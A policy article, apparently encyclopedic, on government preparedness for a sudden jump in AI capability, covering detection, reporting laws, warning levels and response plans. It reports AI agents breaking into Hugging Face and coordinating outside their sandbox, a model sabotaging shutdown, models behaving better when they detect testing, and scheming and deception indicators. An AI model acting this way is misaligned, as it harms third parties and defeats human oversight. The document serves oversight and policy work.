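# Government planning for a sudden jump in AI capability

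## What a sudden capability jump is and why governments might plan for one

Government planning for a sudden jump in AI capability is a branch of emergency preparedness. It covers what a state would do if an AI developer gained, within days or weeks, a system far more capable than existing laws, agencies and safety tests were designed for. States have long kept contingency plans for pandemics, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. Plans for AI are newer and less detailed, and the researchers whose work they draw on disagree about how fast AI can improve.

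Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which specialists count in chips or in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). It produces a very long list of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a thief with a copy needs little else from the company. Developers commonly use a new model inside the company before releasing it, which is called internal deployment, and they never release some models.

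### Jumps, accidents and fast progress

A capability jump is an increase in what the best AI systems can do that is too large and fast for existing rules and plans to handle. The same improvement might therefore be a jump for a country whose regulator needs a year to issue a rule, but manageable for one that had already decided who would act and how.

An AI accident is harm from a system whose abilities people already knew about. The July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test was mostly an accident in this sense. Investigators of an accident look for a fault, and repairing it mostly restores the earlier situation. A sudden capability jump may involve no fault. The model does what its makers hoped, but nobody else has prepared for a model that can do it.

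Steady fast progress is harder to tell from a jump, since both look like impressive new models in quick succession. The difference is that steady progress is predictable. If capability climbs at a constant rate, however steep, officials can extrapolate and time their legislation to it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models part of this distinction mathematically. It compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The resulting number works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Two of the findings make planning harder for governments. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

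In the kind of jump that researchers discuss most, an AI developer automates most of its own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) traces this process through doing research, reviewing it, and deciding what to study and what to release. By November 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had written more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. People still set the higher-level directions and made the important decisions about whether to proceed.

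A jump could also come from a single model, without any feedback loop, if a developer finished training it and found that it could break into well-defended networks or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Biology is probably the worse case. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out, a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. In computer security, defenders may be able to use AI as quickly as attackers do.

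A foreign developer might also take an unexpected lead. The surprise would then be who has the capability. The government would have no domestic company to question and could not order the developer to stop. Some of the danger would come from the government's own reaction. Chan and colleagues note that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who fear this may threaten or take pre-emptive action.

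### The intelligence-explosion argument

Fears of a very large jump mostly rest on an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which yields better systems that speed it up further. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. Chan and colleagues set out the modern version of the idea. Their group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

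A sudden jump could come from AI systems that do AI research. A leading company employs thousands of researchers. Once an AI system can do research as well as an expert, at a running cost similar to that of today's systems, a single developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They would look for better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways to use existing chips. These software advances don't require new factories, so the company could use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware would take years. The improved system would amount to a larger and more capable workforce, which would find the next advance sooner.

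Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency (*r* above 1), the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at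 today's pace would take about five weeks.

Other bottlenecks may well emerge. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. The supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present pace past 2028, although models now learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding. Some research tasks may resist automation. A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how capable the workforce is. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these frictions mixed, and they have no direct evidence on some of them. They conclude that an explosion is possible, which is a weaker claim than the tenfold figure might suggest.

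Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also vary. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. The paper studies a milder condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The difference hardly matters to a government, because several years of progress in a few months would be too fast for almost any plan now in force.

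### Why the first evidence would lie inside a company

If a developer's research began to accelerate, its own staff would be the first able to notice. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Signs of acceleration would appear in internal records, such as how much compute goes to AI researchers, what share of new advances they produce, and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Developers publish some of this information, but only voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own metrics, as Pistillo and colleagues complain. The reports released with new models describe the models rather than the research process behind them.

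Even the staff may see only part of it. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

Outside reviewers depend on the information a company gives them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey to be weak evidence about the level of risk and thought the overall argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. It also noted that the report relied heavily on material the public could not see, including internal test suites and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

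### How likely a jump is

Some measurements from 2026 look very much like a jump. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% among leading models at its release in March 2026. On 3 September it recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same model scored 99.9% that day when it ran with OpenAI's context-management features, so the software around a model can also matter a great deal. The length of task that AI systems can complete has also grown faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019, though later readings put it nearer four months. METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so governments may be unable to rely on this measure during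 a jump, when they would want it.

AI developers also claim that their systems are doing more of their research. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026, though the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

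Broader measures show steadier progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's score is close to that trend. This is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 result, because scores on a hard test can stay near zero until models reach its level of difficulty, then rise most of the way to the maximum within months as general ability steadily improves. A jump on one test is therefore weak evidence of a general jump, but fairly good evidence that a particular skill can go from absent to common in half a year. For some skills, that would be enough to cause an emergency.

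Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. They multiply the return to research effort by the extra research effort that a more capable model supplies, and then by the extra capability that better algorithms yield. If the product exceeds 1, the loop sustains itself. They set the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, so a one-point rise on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5). To estimate the actual increase, they used a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% a point, below the 15% required, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

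So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period, though the 9% is expected to be rising. The inputs are rough enough that this conclusion could change. With a return to research of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 8%, below the 9%.

In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, but that finding soon became dated. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with internal AI systems likely contributing. They add that redactions hid most of the decisive evidence. Anthropic also announced in a securities filing that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR's estimate is limited to well-specified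 tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration confined to easily checked work, such as coding and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. They also describe growth spurts, which stall once the parts of research that AI cannot help with become the bottleneck.

Forecasts vary widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 among experts for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outdoes nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a median of 2047. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. A 2025 METR pilot study bears more directly on a sudden jump.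 In it, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029.

Groups that expect early dates have often revised their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, the title of the group's latest update placed the intelligence explosion in 2027.

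A full intelligence explosion within the next two years would require several uncertain conditions to hold together. A narrower jump, in hacking ability or in one developer's speed of research, would require far fewer and looks considerably more likely, so it would be a mistake to give a single probability for both. The median forecast dates for general AI provide little evidence for or against a narrower jump.

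### Why plan for something that may not happen

Governments might plan for a sudden jump in AI capability even if it is unlikely, largely because they would have little time to make decisions during one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

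Even if technology sped up in this way, people and procedures would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. That was during a pandemic, when everyone was trying to hurry, and a statute or a treaty takes longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI might help with some of the problems it brings, so the work to do now is on problems that would arrive before that help and on solutions that are feasible only beforehand. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments should prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. If the chance of a jump is anywhere near the superforecasters' 8%, planning for one is worth a few officials' time.

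Planning for a speculative event risks overreach. Officials who hold emergency powers for a jump have an incentive to conclude that one is happening, and the evidence would be technical, partly secret and open to dispute, as the gap between 9% and 15% shows. Badly drafted powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours, an abuse that Chan and colleagues themselves warn against. Cunningham and colleagues worry that rapid change might give political elites a temporary spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions.

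These are good reasons to distrust broad powers that one official can activate alone. They are much weaker reasons to oppose measures that restrain companies very little, such as a duty on companies to report or a rehearsed list of whom to call. Those measures would also be useful in an ordinary accident. Having no plan doesn't prevent overreach either, because a government caught unprepared would improvise, probably with the broadest power it could find.

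### The parts of a response plan

A full plan begins with detecting the jump, through company reports, the government's own tests or intelligence on foreign developers. Someone must then take charge, which in the United States might be the Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 or an older agency. Whoever leads has to notify allies, and perhaps rivals, before they hear of the event some other way and assume the worst. The government then uses its legal powers, for instance to demand information from the developer or order it to keep a model offline. If those orders are not enough, it may temporarily restrict compute, which is needed to train or run any large model. Investigators need access to the model to find out what it can do and how it gained those abilities. The plan ends with a stand-down, which formally closes the emergency and ends the special powers used in it. Officials would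 do well to set the criteria for standing down before an emergency starts, because the model's weights will still exist when it is over, and there will always be an argument for waiting longer.

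## How a government would find out

A government might learn of a capability jump from the company that built the model, an employee of that company, the government's own tests, or outside evidence such as electricity use. Each source would reveal some kinds of jump and miss others. The law does not require companies to share most of what they know.

### Evidence from inside the company

Capability tests provide the most direct evidence. Developers give a new model sets of problems in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, and compare its scores with thresholds they chose beforehand. A sudden gain in hacking ability would probably show up in these tests first. This is more or less what happened with Anthropic's model Mythos in April 2026. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic described Mythos as "far ahead" of other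 models in cybersecurity, limited access to approved organisations and briefed senior US officials. In response to this voluntary warning, the White House began to consider a formal review process for new models.

Tests only find abilities that somebody thought to test for, and they can't measure further improvement in a model that already gets full marks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes experiments on this by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The models' written reasoning often identified the situation as an evaluation, and they took fewer covert actions when it did, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

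A company's internal measures of research automation would be more useful for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they could show an acceleration before there was a finished model to test. They would not show a jump that came from a single training run. They are also easy to misread, since a company can double the code it writes without doubling its discoveries. To tell whether a new figure was unusual, officials would need figures from ordinary months, measured the same way.

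Employees could explain what the figures mean, or reveal that the company had withheld them. Legal protection for these employees is patchy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, has a reporting channel for "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's law uses the same definition. An engineer who noticed that research had doubled in speed, but whose job had nothing to do with safety, would apparently not be covered. Whistleblowers may also have only some of the relevant information, and will probably take more than a few days to decide whether to risk their careers.

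### Evidence from outside the company

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see abilities the safeguards might hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secrets about weapons or networks that no company knows.

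The testers have far fewer staff and much less compute than the companies, as Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold. A more basic problem is that the agreements concern testing before public release, so a model that a company kept for its own research might reach the government late or not at all.

Compute and energy use are harder to hide. A very large training run needs a data centre with a heavy power supply, and chip makers, cloud companies and grid operators each see some part of it. Satellite images can show such buildings abroad. Because construction is slow, these sources could in some cases warn of an unusually large run months ahead. They would probably miss a jump driven by better software on existing chips, since power use could stay flat. Nobody can tell from an electricity meter whether the chips are serving customers, training a new model or running a million AI researchers.

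Intelligence collection matters most for foreign developers, because a government cannot order them to report. Analysts might notice bulk purchases of chips, researchers who stop publishing, or new security around a laboratory, but all of these also happen when a company is merely being secretive. The law limits how American agencies can spy on American companies, so better intelligence still could not replace reporting at home.

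### Five warning levels

Intelligence agencies combine weak signs using a method called indications and warning. Analysts decide in advance which observations would matter, then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply it to loss of control. They use "indicator" for a behaviour that would be a warning sign in theory, and "indication" for a documented case of it.

They list seven indicators. Three are scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate; deception, which means systematically giving people false beliefs; and manipulation, which means finding and exploiting vulnerable people or situations. The other four are resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, having learned a wrong goal that happened to work during training, and drifting away from the behaviour the system's makers intended. IST's scale has a baseline and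 five warning levels above it.

| Level | What people would have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
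| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale, or a system that has already pursued its own objectives with cascading effects |

The scale would give officials a common vocabulary, and they could use it to rate evidence that falls well short of a disaster. In one experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. This clearly indicates resistance to shutdown, but it happened in a laboratory, so by itself it would count as Level 1.

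Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now. Their evidence rules out the baseline, since they document every indicator at least in experiments. Above the baseline, the scale can be ambiguous. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents were under evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the break-in caused measurable harm, which is one of the criteria for Level 4. A government that adopted the scale would need a rule for such cases, preferably one that assigns the highest level for which any criterion is met.

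The scale is also a poor guide to a capability jump, because it tracks how AI systems behave, not how capable they are. A perfectly obedient model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would produce no indications. A government would therefore need a second scale for ability, based on the tests and research measures above. The IST report lists other limits of the first scale: AI systems may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, they may already be in wide use by Level 4, and they can act faster than people can respond.

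### What developers have to report

Three American states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. The EU has binding rules and a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply with them.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must a company report a purely internal capability gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Not as an incident. Risk summaries every three months may mention it |
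| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident, largely as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not as an incident. Summaries probably as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (core duties from 1 January 2028) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General (in imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police) | Not as an incident. Risk summaries every three months may mention it |
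| EU AI Act (in force) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Training compute that reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or will do so | Two weeks | European Commission | No, though the notice may reveal a large new model |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incident, including theft of model weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not before release |

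The trigger is more important than the deadline. Illinois lists four kinds of critical safety incident, in wording that closely follows California's. Three of them require that something has already gone badly wrong:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

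A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of the weights of the world's most capable model would not trigger a report until somebody was hurt.

Only the fourth kind can give early warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and has an obvious conflict of interest.

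California and Illinois set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives California's limits as 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent public threat. Illinois gives developers 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. They need not finish investigating before they report, and they may amend the report later. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept the 72-hour limit. New York also chose 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's.

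None of the three counts a gain in ability alone as an incident, however large. If a model became ten times better at AI research overnight but harmed and deceived nobody, the company would have nothing to report under these clauses. The state might still learn of it later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that California requires developers to share assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Illinois asks large developers for a summary of "any assessment" of this kind, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The summaries are confidential, and in Illinois only officials with a specific need to know may read them, which protects trade secrets but reduces the number of people who might notice a pattern.

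In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. European authorities could therefore learn of a theft that no American state would hear about.

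Article 52 comes closest to providing advance warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs well ahead, the notice could arrive before training ends. The Commission would learn how much compute went into the model but not what the model can do. The Act also largely exempts models used only for research before they reach the market, so a company that meant to keep a model to itself could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

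A better trigger for this purpose would be a change in ability or in the pace of research, whether or not anyone had been harmed. For example, developers might have to report within three days when a model crosses one of their own danger thresholds, or when their measured rate of algorithmic progress doubles. Companies already choose the thresholds and collect much of the data. But a company could avoid reporting by setting its thresholds high, so a regulator would need some say in them.

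### The federal practices of October 2026

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary reporting, although a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report within 72 hours. On 16 October 2026, three agencies published ten "key practices" for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI. The practices use the administration's term for AI in general, "super intelligence" (SI).

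According to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and serve to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The summary describes an "SI control near-miss" as an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

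"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, it was instructed, so the event is not a control incident. The agencies wanted to separate control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity, where the computer system is the target. A single event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company.

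The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For detection, operators should define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keep the logs where agents cannot alter them. They should also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches a place it should never be. Once a company has met its legal duties, the agencies ask it to share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and to explain the unsanctioned actions rather than only list the damaged systems.

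Near-misses are probably the most valuable part of this. They are likely far more common than disasters, so they can show a trend before anyone is hurt, and the state laws do not require companies to report them. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes NIST calling the document voluntary, and a company with an embarrassing near-miss has good reason not to report it. The law firm expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which might encourage some to comply.

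Even with full compliance, a jump in ability would go unreported if the model took no uninstructed action. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority about a qualifying event, from information sharing, which is a continuous exchange about safety. News of a capability jump currently fits only under information sharing. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine whether AI needs its own reporting arrangements, and workshop participants warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react.

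### The Hugging Face incident, July to September 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents that broke into it were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, METR's investigation and press coverage.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents join an attack on Hugging Face. The agents, supposedly isolated, exchange more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI has not connected its agents with an attack |
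| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, including any official who follows the news, knows of a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely attackers and moves to contain them | OpenAI knows the probable source |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks | The public knows that the incident has disrupted OpenAI's work |
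| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish reports | The public knows how many agents took part and how they coordinated |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | Congress begins to ask for its own answers |

Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. The victim had already disclosed the break-in. The full scale became public 46 days after the attack began. A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, and California's 15-day rule by 4 August.

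It is far from clear that California's rule applied. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents' unsanctioned messages might count as deception that subverted OpenAI's monitoring, but someone would also have to conclude that they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident is much easier to classify under the October definitions. It was an SI control incident because the agents took significant uninstructed actions that broke the limits of their task, but reporting it would have been voluntary.

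Companies took longer to discover or disclose some other incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga notes that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare portal after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May. The co-founder has a commercial interest in the subject, but the delays he cites are specific. He also points out that the federal practices are written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and the victims were doing neither. Victims may notice an incident first, so a government would benefit from giving them somewhere to report it too.

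### What a delay costs

How much a reporting delay matters depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d/T*) during a delay of *d* days. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, a 15-day delay gives 2^(15/122), or about 1.09. By the time officials receive the report, capability is roughly 9% higher than when the report was prompted, an increase that almost any plan could tolerate.

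If progress becomes ten times faster, as in Chan and colleagues' scenario, the doubling time falls to about 12 days. During the same 15-day delay, capability would then grow to 2^(15/12), or about 2.4, times its original level.

| Delay before the government hears | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.01 times | 1.06 times |
| 72 hours | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
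| 15 days | 1.09 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | nearly 200 times |

Shortages of compute or data might well stop the growth long before it reached the bottom right figure, so that figure is not a forecast. But at that speed, quarterly summaries would be useless, and they are the only way an American state would learn of a purely internal gain. A 72-hour reporting limit would work much better, provided the company noticed promptly. If the company took nine days to notice, as OpenAI did in July, and three more to report, capability would have doubled by the time the government heard. If it took 15 days to report, as California allows, capability would have quadrupled.

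### How far to trust an alarm

Fast reports would also bring false alarms, which would outnumber real ones even if the warning system were good. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of a real jump in any quarter, and that the system detects 90% of jumps but raises a false alarm in 5% of quarters without one. Few real warning systems would be more accurate than this, yet false alarms would outnumber real ones by nearly three to one.

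Over 1,000 such quarters there would be 20 real jumps, and the alarm would catch 18 of them. It would also sound falsely in 49 of the other 980 quarters, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, would be right. A government that seized data centres as soon as the alarm sounded would be doing so needlessly almost three times out of four. After a few such mistakes, officials would probably start to ignore the alarm.

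Although the alarm is usually false, it still raises the chance of a jump from 2% to 27%, which easily justifies modest steps that officials can reverse. They could question the developer, send in testers and alert the people who would have to decide on anything stronger. If a second check of the same quality were also positive, the chance would rise to about 87%, and much more forceful measures would be reasonable.

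That last figure holds only if the two checks go wrong independently. If both relied on the same company's logs, one error could make both wrong. Government tests of the model would be a better second check on a company's report than another reading of its internal figures. If the jump is in the speed of research, there may be no finished model to test, so officials would need access to the company's raw records and people able to interpret them.

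## Response plans, severity levels and lead agencies

Even when an alarm and an independent check agree that a capability jump is probably under way, a government still has to settle who is in charge and what they may do. Emergency plans settle this beforehand. Plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks mostly share five elements:

- a severity scale, which sorts events into levels;
- an escalation rule, which fixes the evidence that moves an event up a level and who makes that decision;
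- a lead agency for each level, whose decisions the other agencies follow;
- tasks that each agency receives in advance, so that nobody spends the first day arguing over who should call the hospitals;
- a rule for moving back down, since few officials want to be the one who ended an emergency too early.

A severity scale is of little use on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's five warning levels, for example, describe evidence of AI misbehaviour, and a government would still have to decide who responds at each level and what they do.

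The response to a capability jump could escalate as the evidence gets stronger, since a single alarm would usually be false. Level 1 might begin with one credible alarm. The government's AI testers would lead, but they could do little more than question the developer and examine the model. Level 2 would require a second check using different data, and would put a senior official in charge of several agencies. Level 3 would require signs that the capability had spread beyond the developer or that the developer's staff could not control the model. Each level might lapse after two weeks unless the lead official renewed it based on new evidence. These details are arbitrary, but any written rule would save officials from arguing about thresholds during the event.

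### The American plan for cyberattacks

The most complete American model is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. In November 2026 Newsweek reported that the government had a plan for a "black" cyberattack, the most severe level. *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of that report, identifies the document as a draft update that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, released in December 2024. Public comment on the draft closed on 14 February 2025. The black level therefore predates the AI incidents of 2026 and has no special connection with them.

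| Level | Colour | Kind of incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on, for example, national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Serious, with significant consequences likely |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives |

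Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5* quotes Newsweek on each agency's role. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group runs the federal response. The FBI investigates and counters the threat, CISA gives technical help to the organisations under attack, and intelligence officials gather and analyse information about the attacker. The 2016 presidential directive behind the plan classes incidents at Level 3 and above as significant and calls for such a group to handle them. The group dissolves once the agencies no longer need the extra coordination. As written, the plan therefore has all five elements.

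The federal cyber incident response plan would probably work reasonably well if an AI system were attacking something, because CISA can help a hospital restore its network before anyone knows whether the intruder was a person or a model. But the plan's severity scale grades incidents by their effects, so a capability jump alone would rate low. A model that could break into most networks but had not yet broken into any would be Level 0, if it counted as an incident at all. Officials could assign a higher level based on a forecast, since Levels 3 and 4 concern likely effects. To make that forecast, they would need to know what the model could do, and neither the FBI nor CISA is the agency that usually tests AI models.

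Some older American work on infrastructure failures would be useful whatever the cause. A 2018 report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council warned that a major power failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and health care. CISA guidance from 2022 warned of confusion, communication problems and lost digital evidence in the first two days after a cyberattack, and of exhausted staff if the response lasted a long time. Losing evidence might matter even more after a capability jump, because the model's training records may be the only way to learn how it gained its abilities.

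A newer group covers the cybersecurity part of the gap. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the White House arranged in July for AI developers and providers of essential services to share the software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find, and to coordinate their responses. If a new model found thousands of flaws in banking software, this group could help the banks repair them, but it could do little if the new ability were in biology or AI research.

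### The Super Intelligence Force

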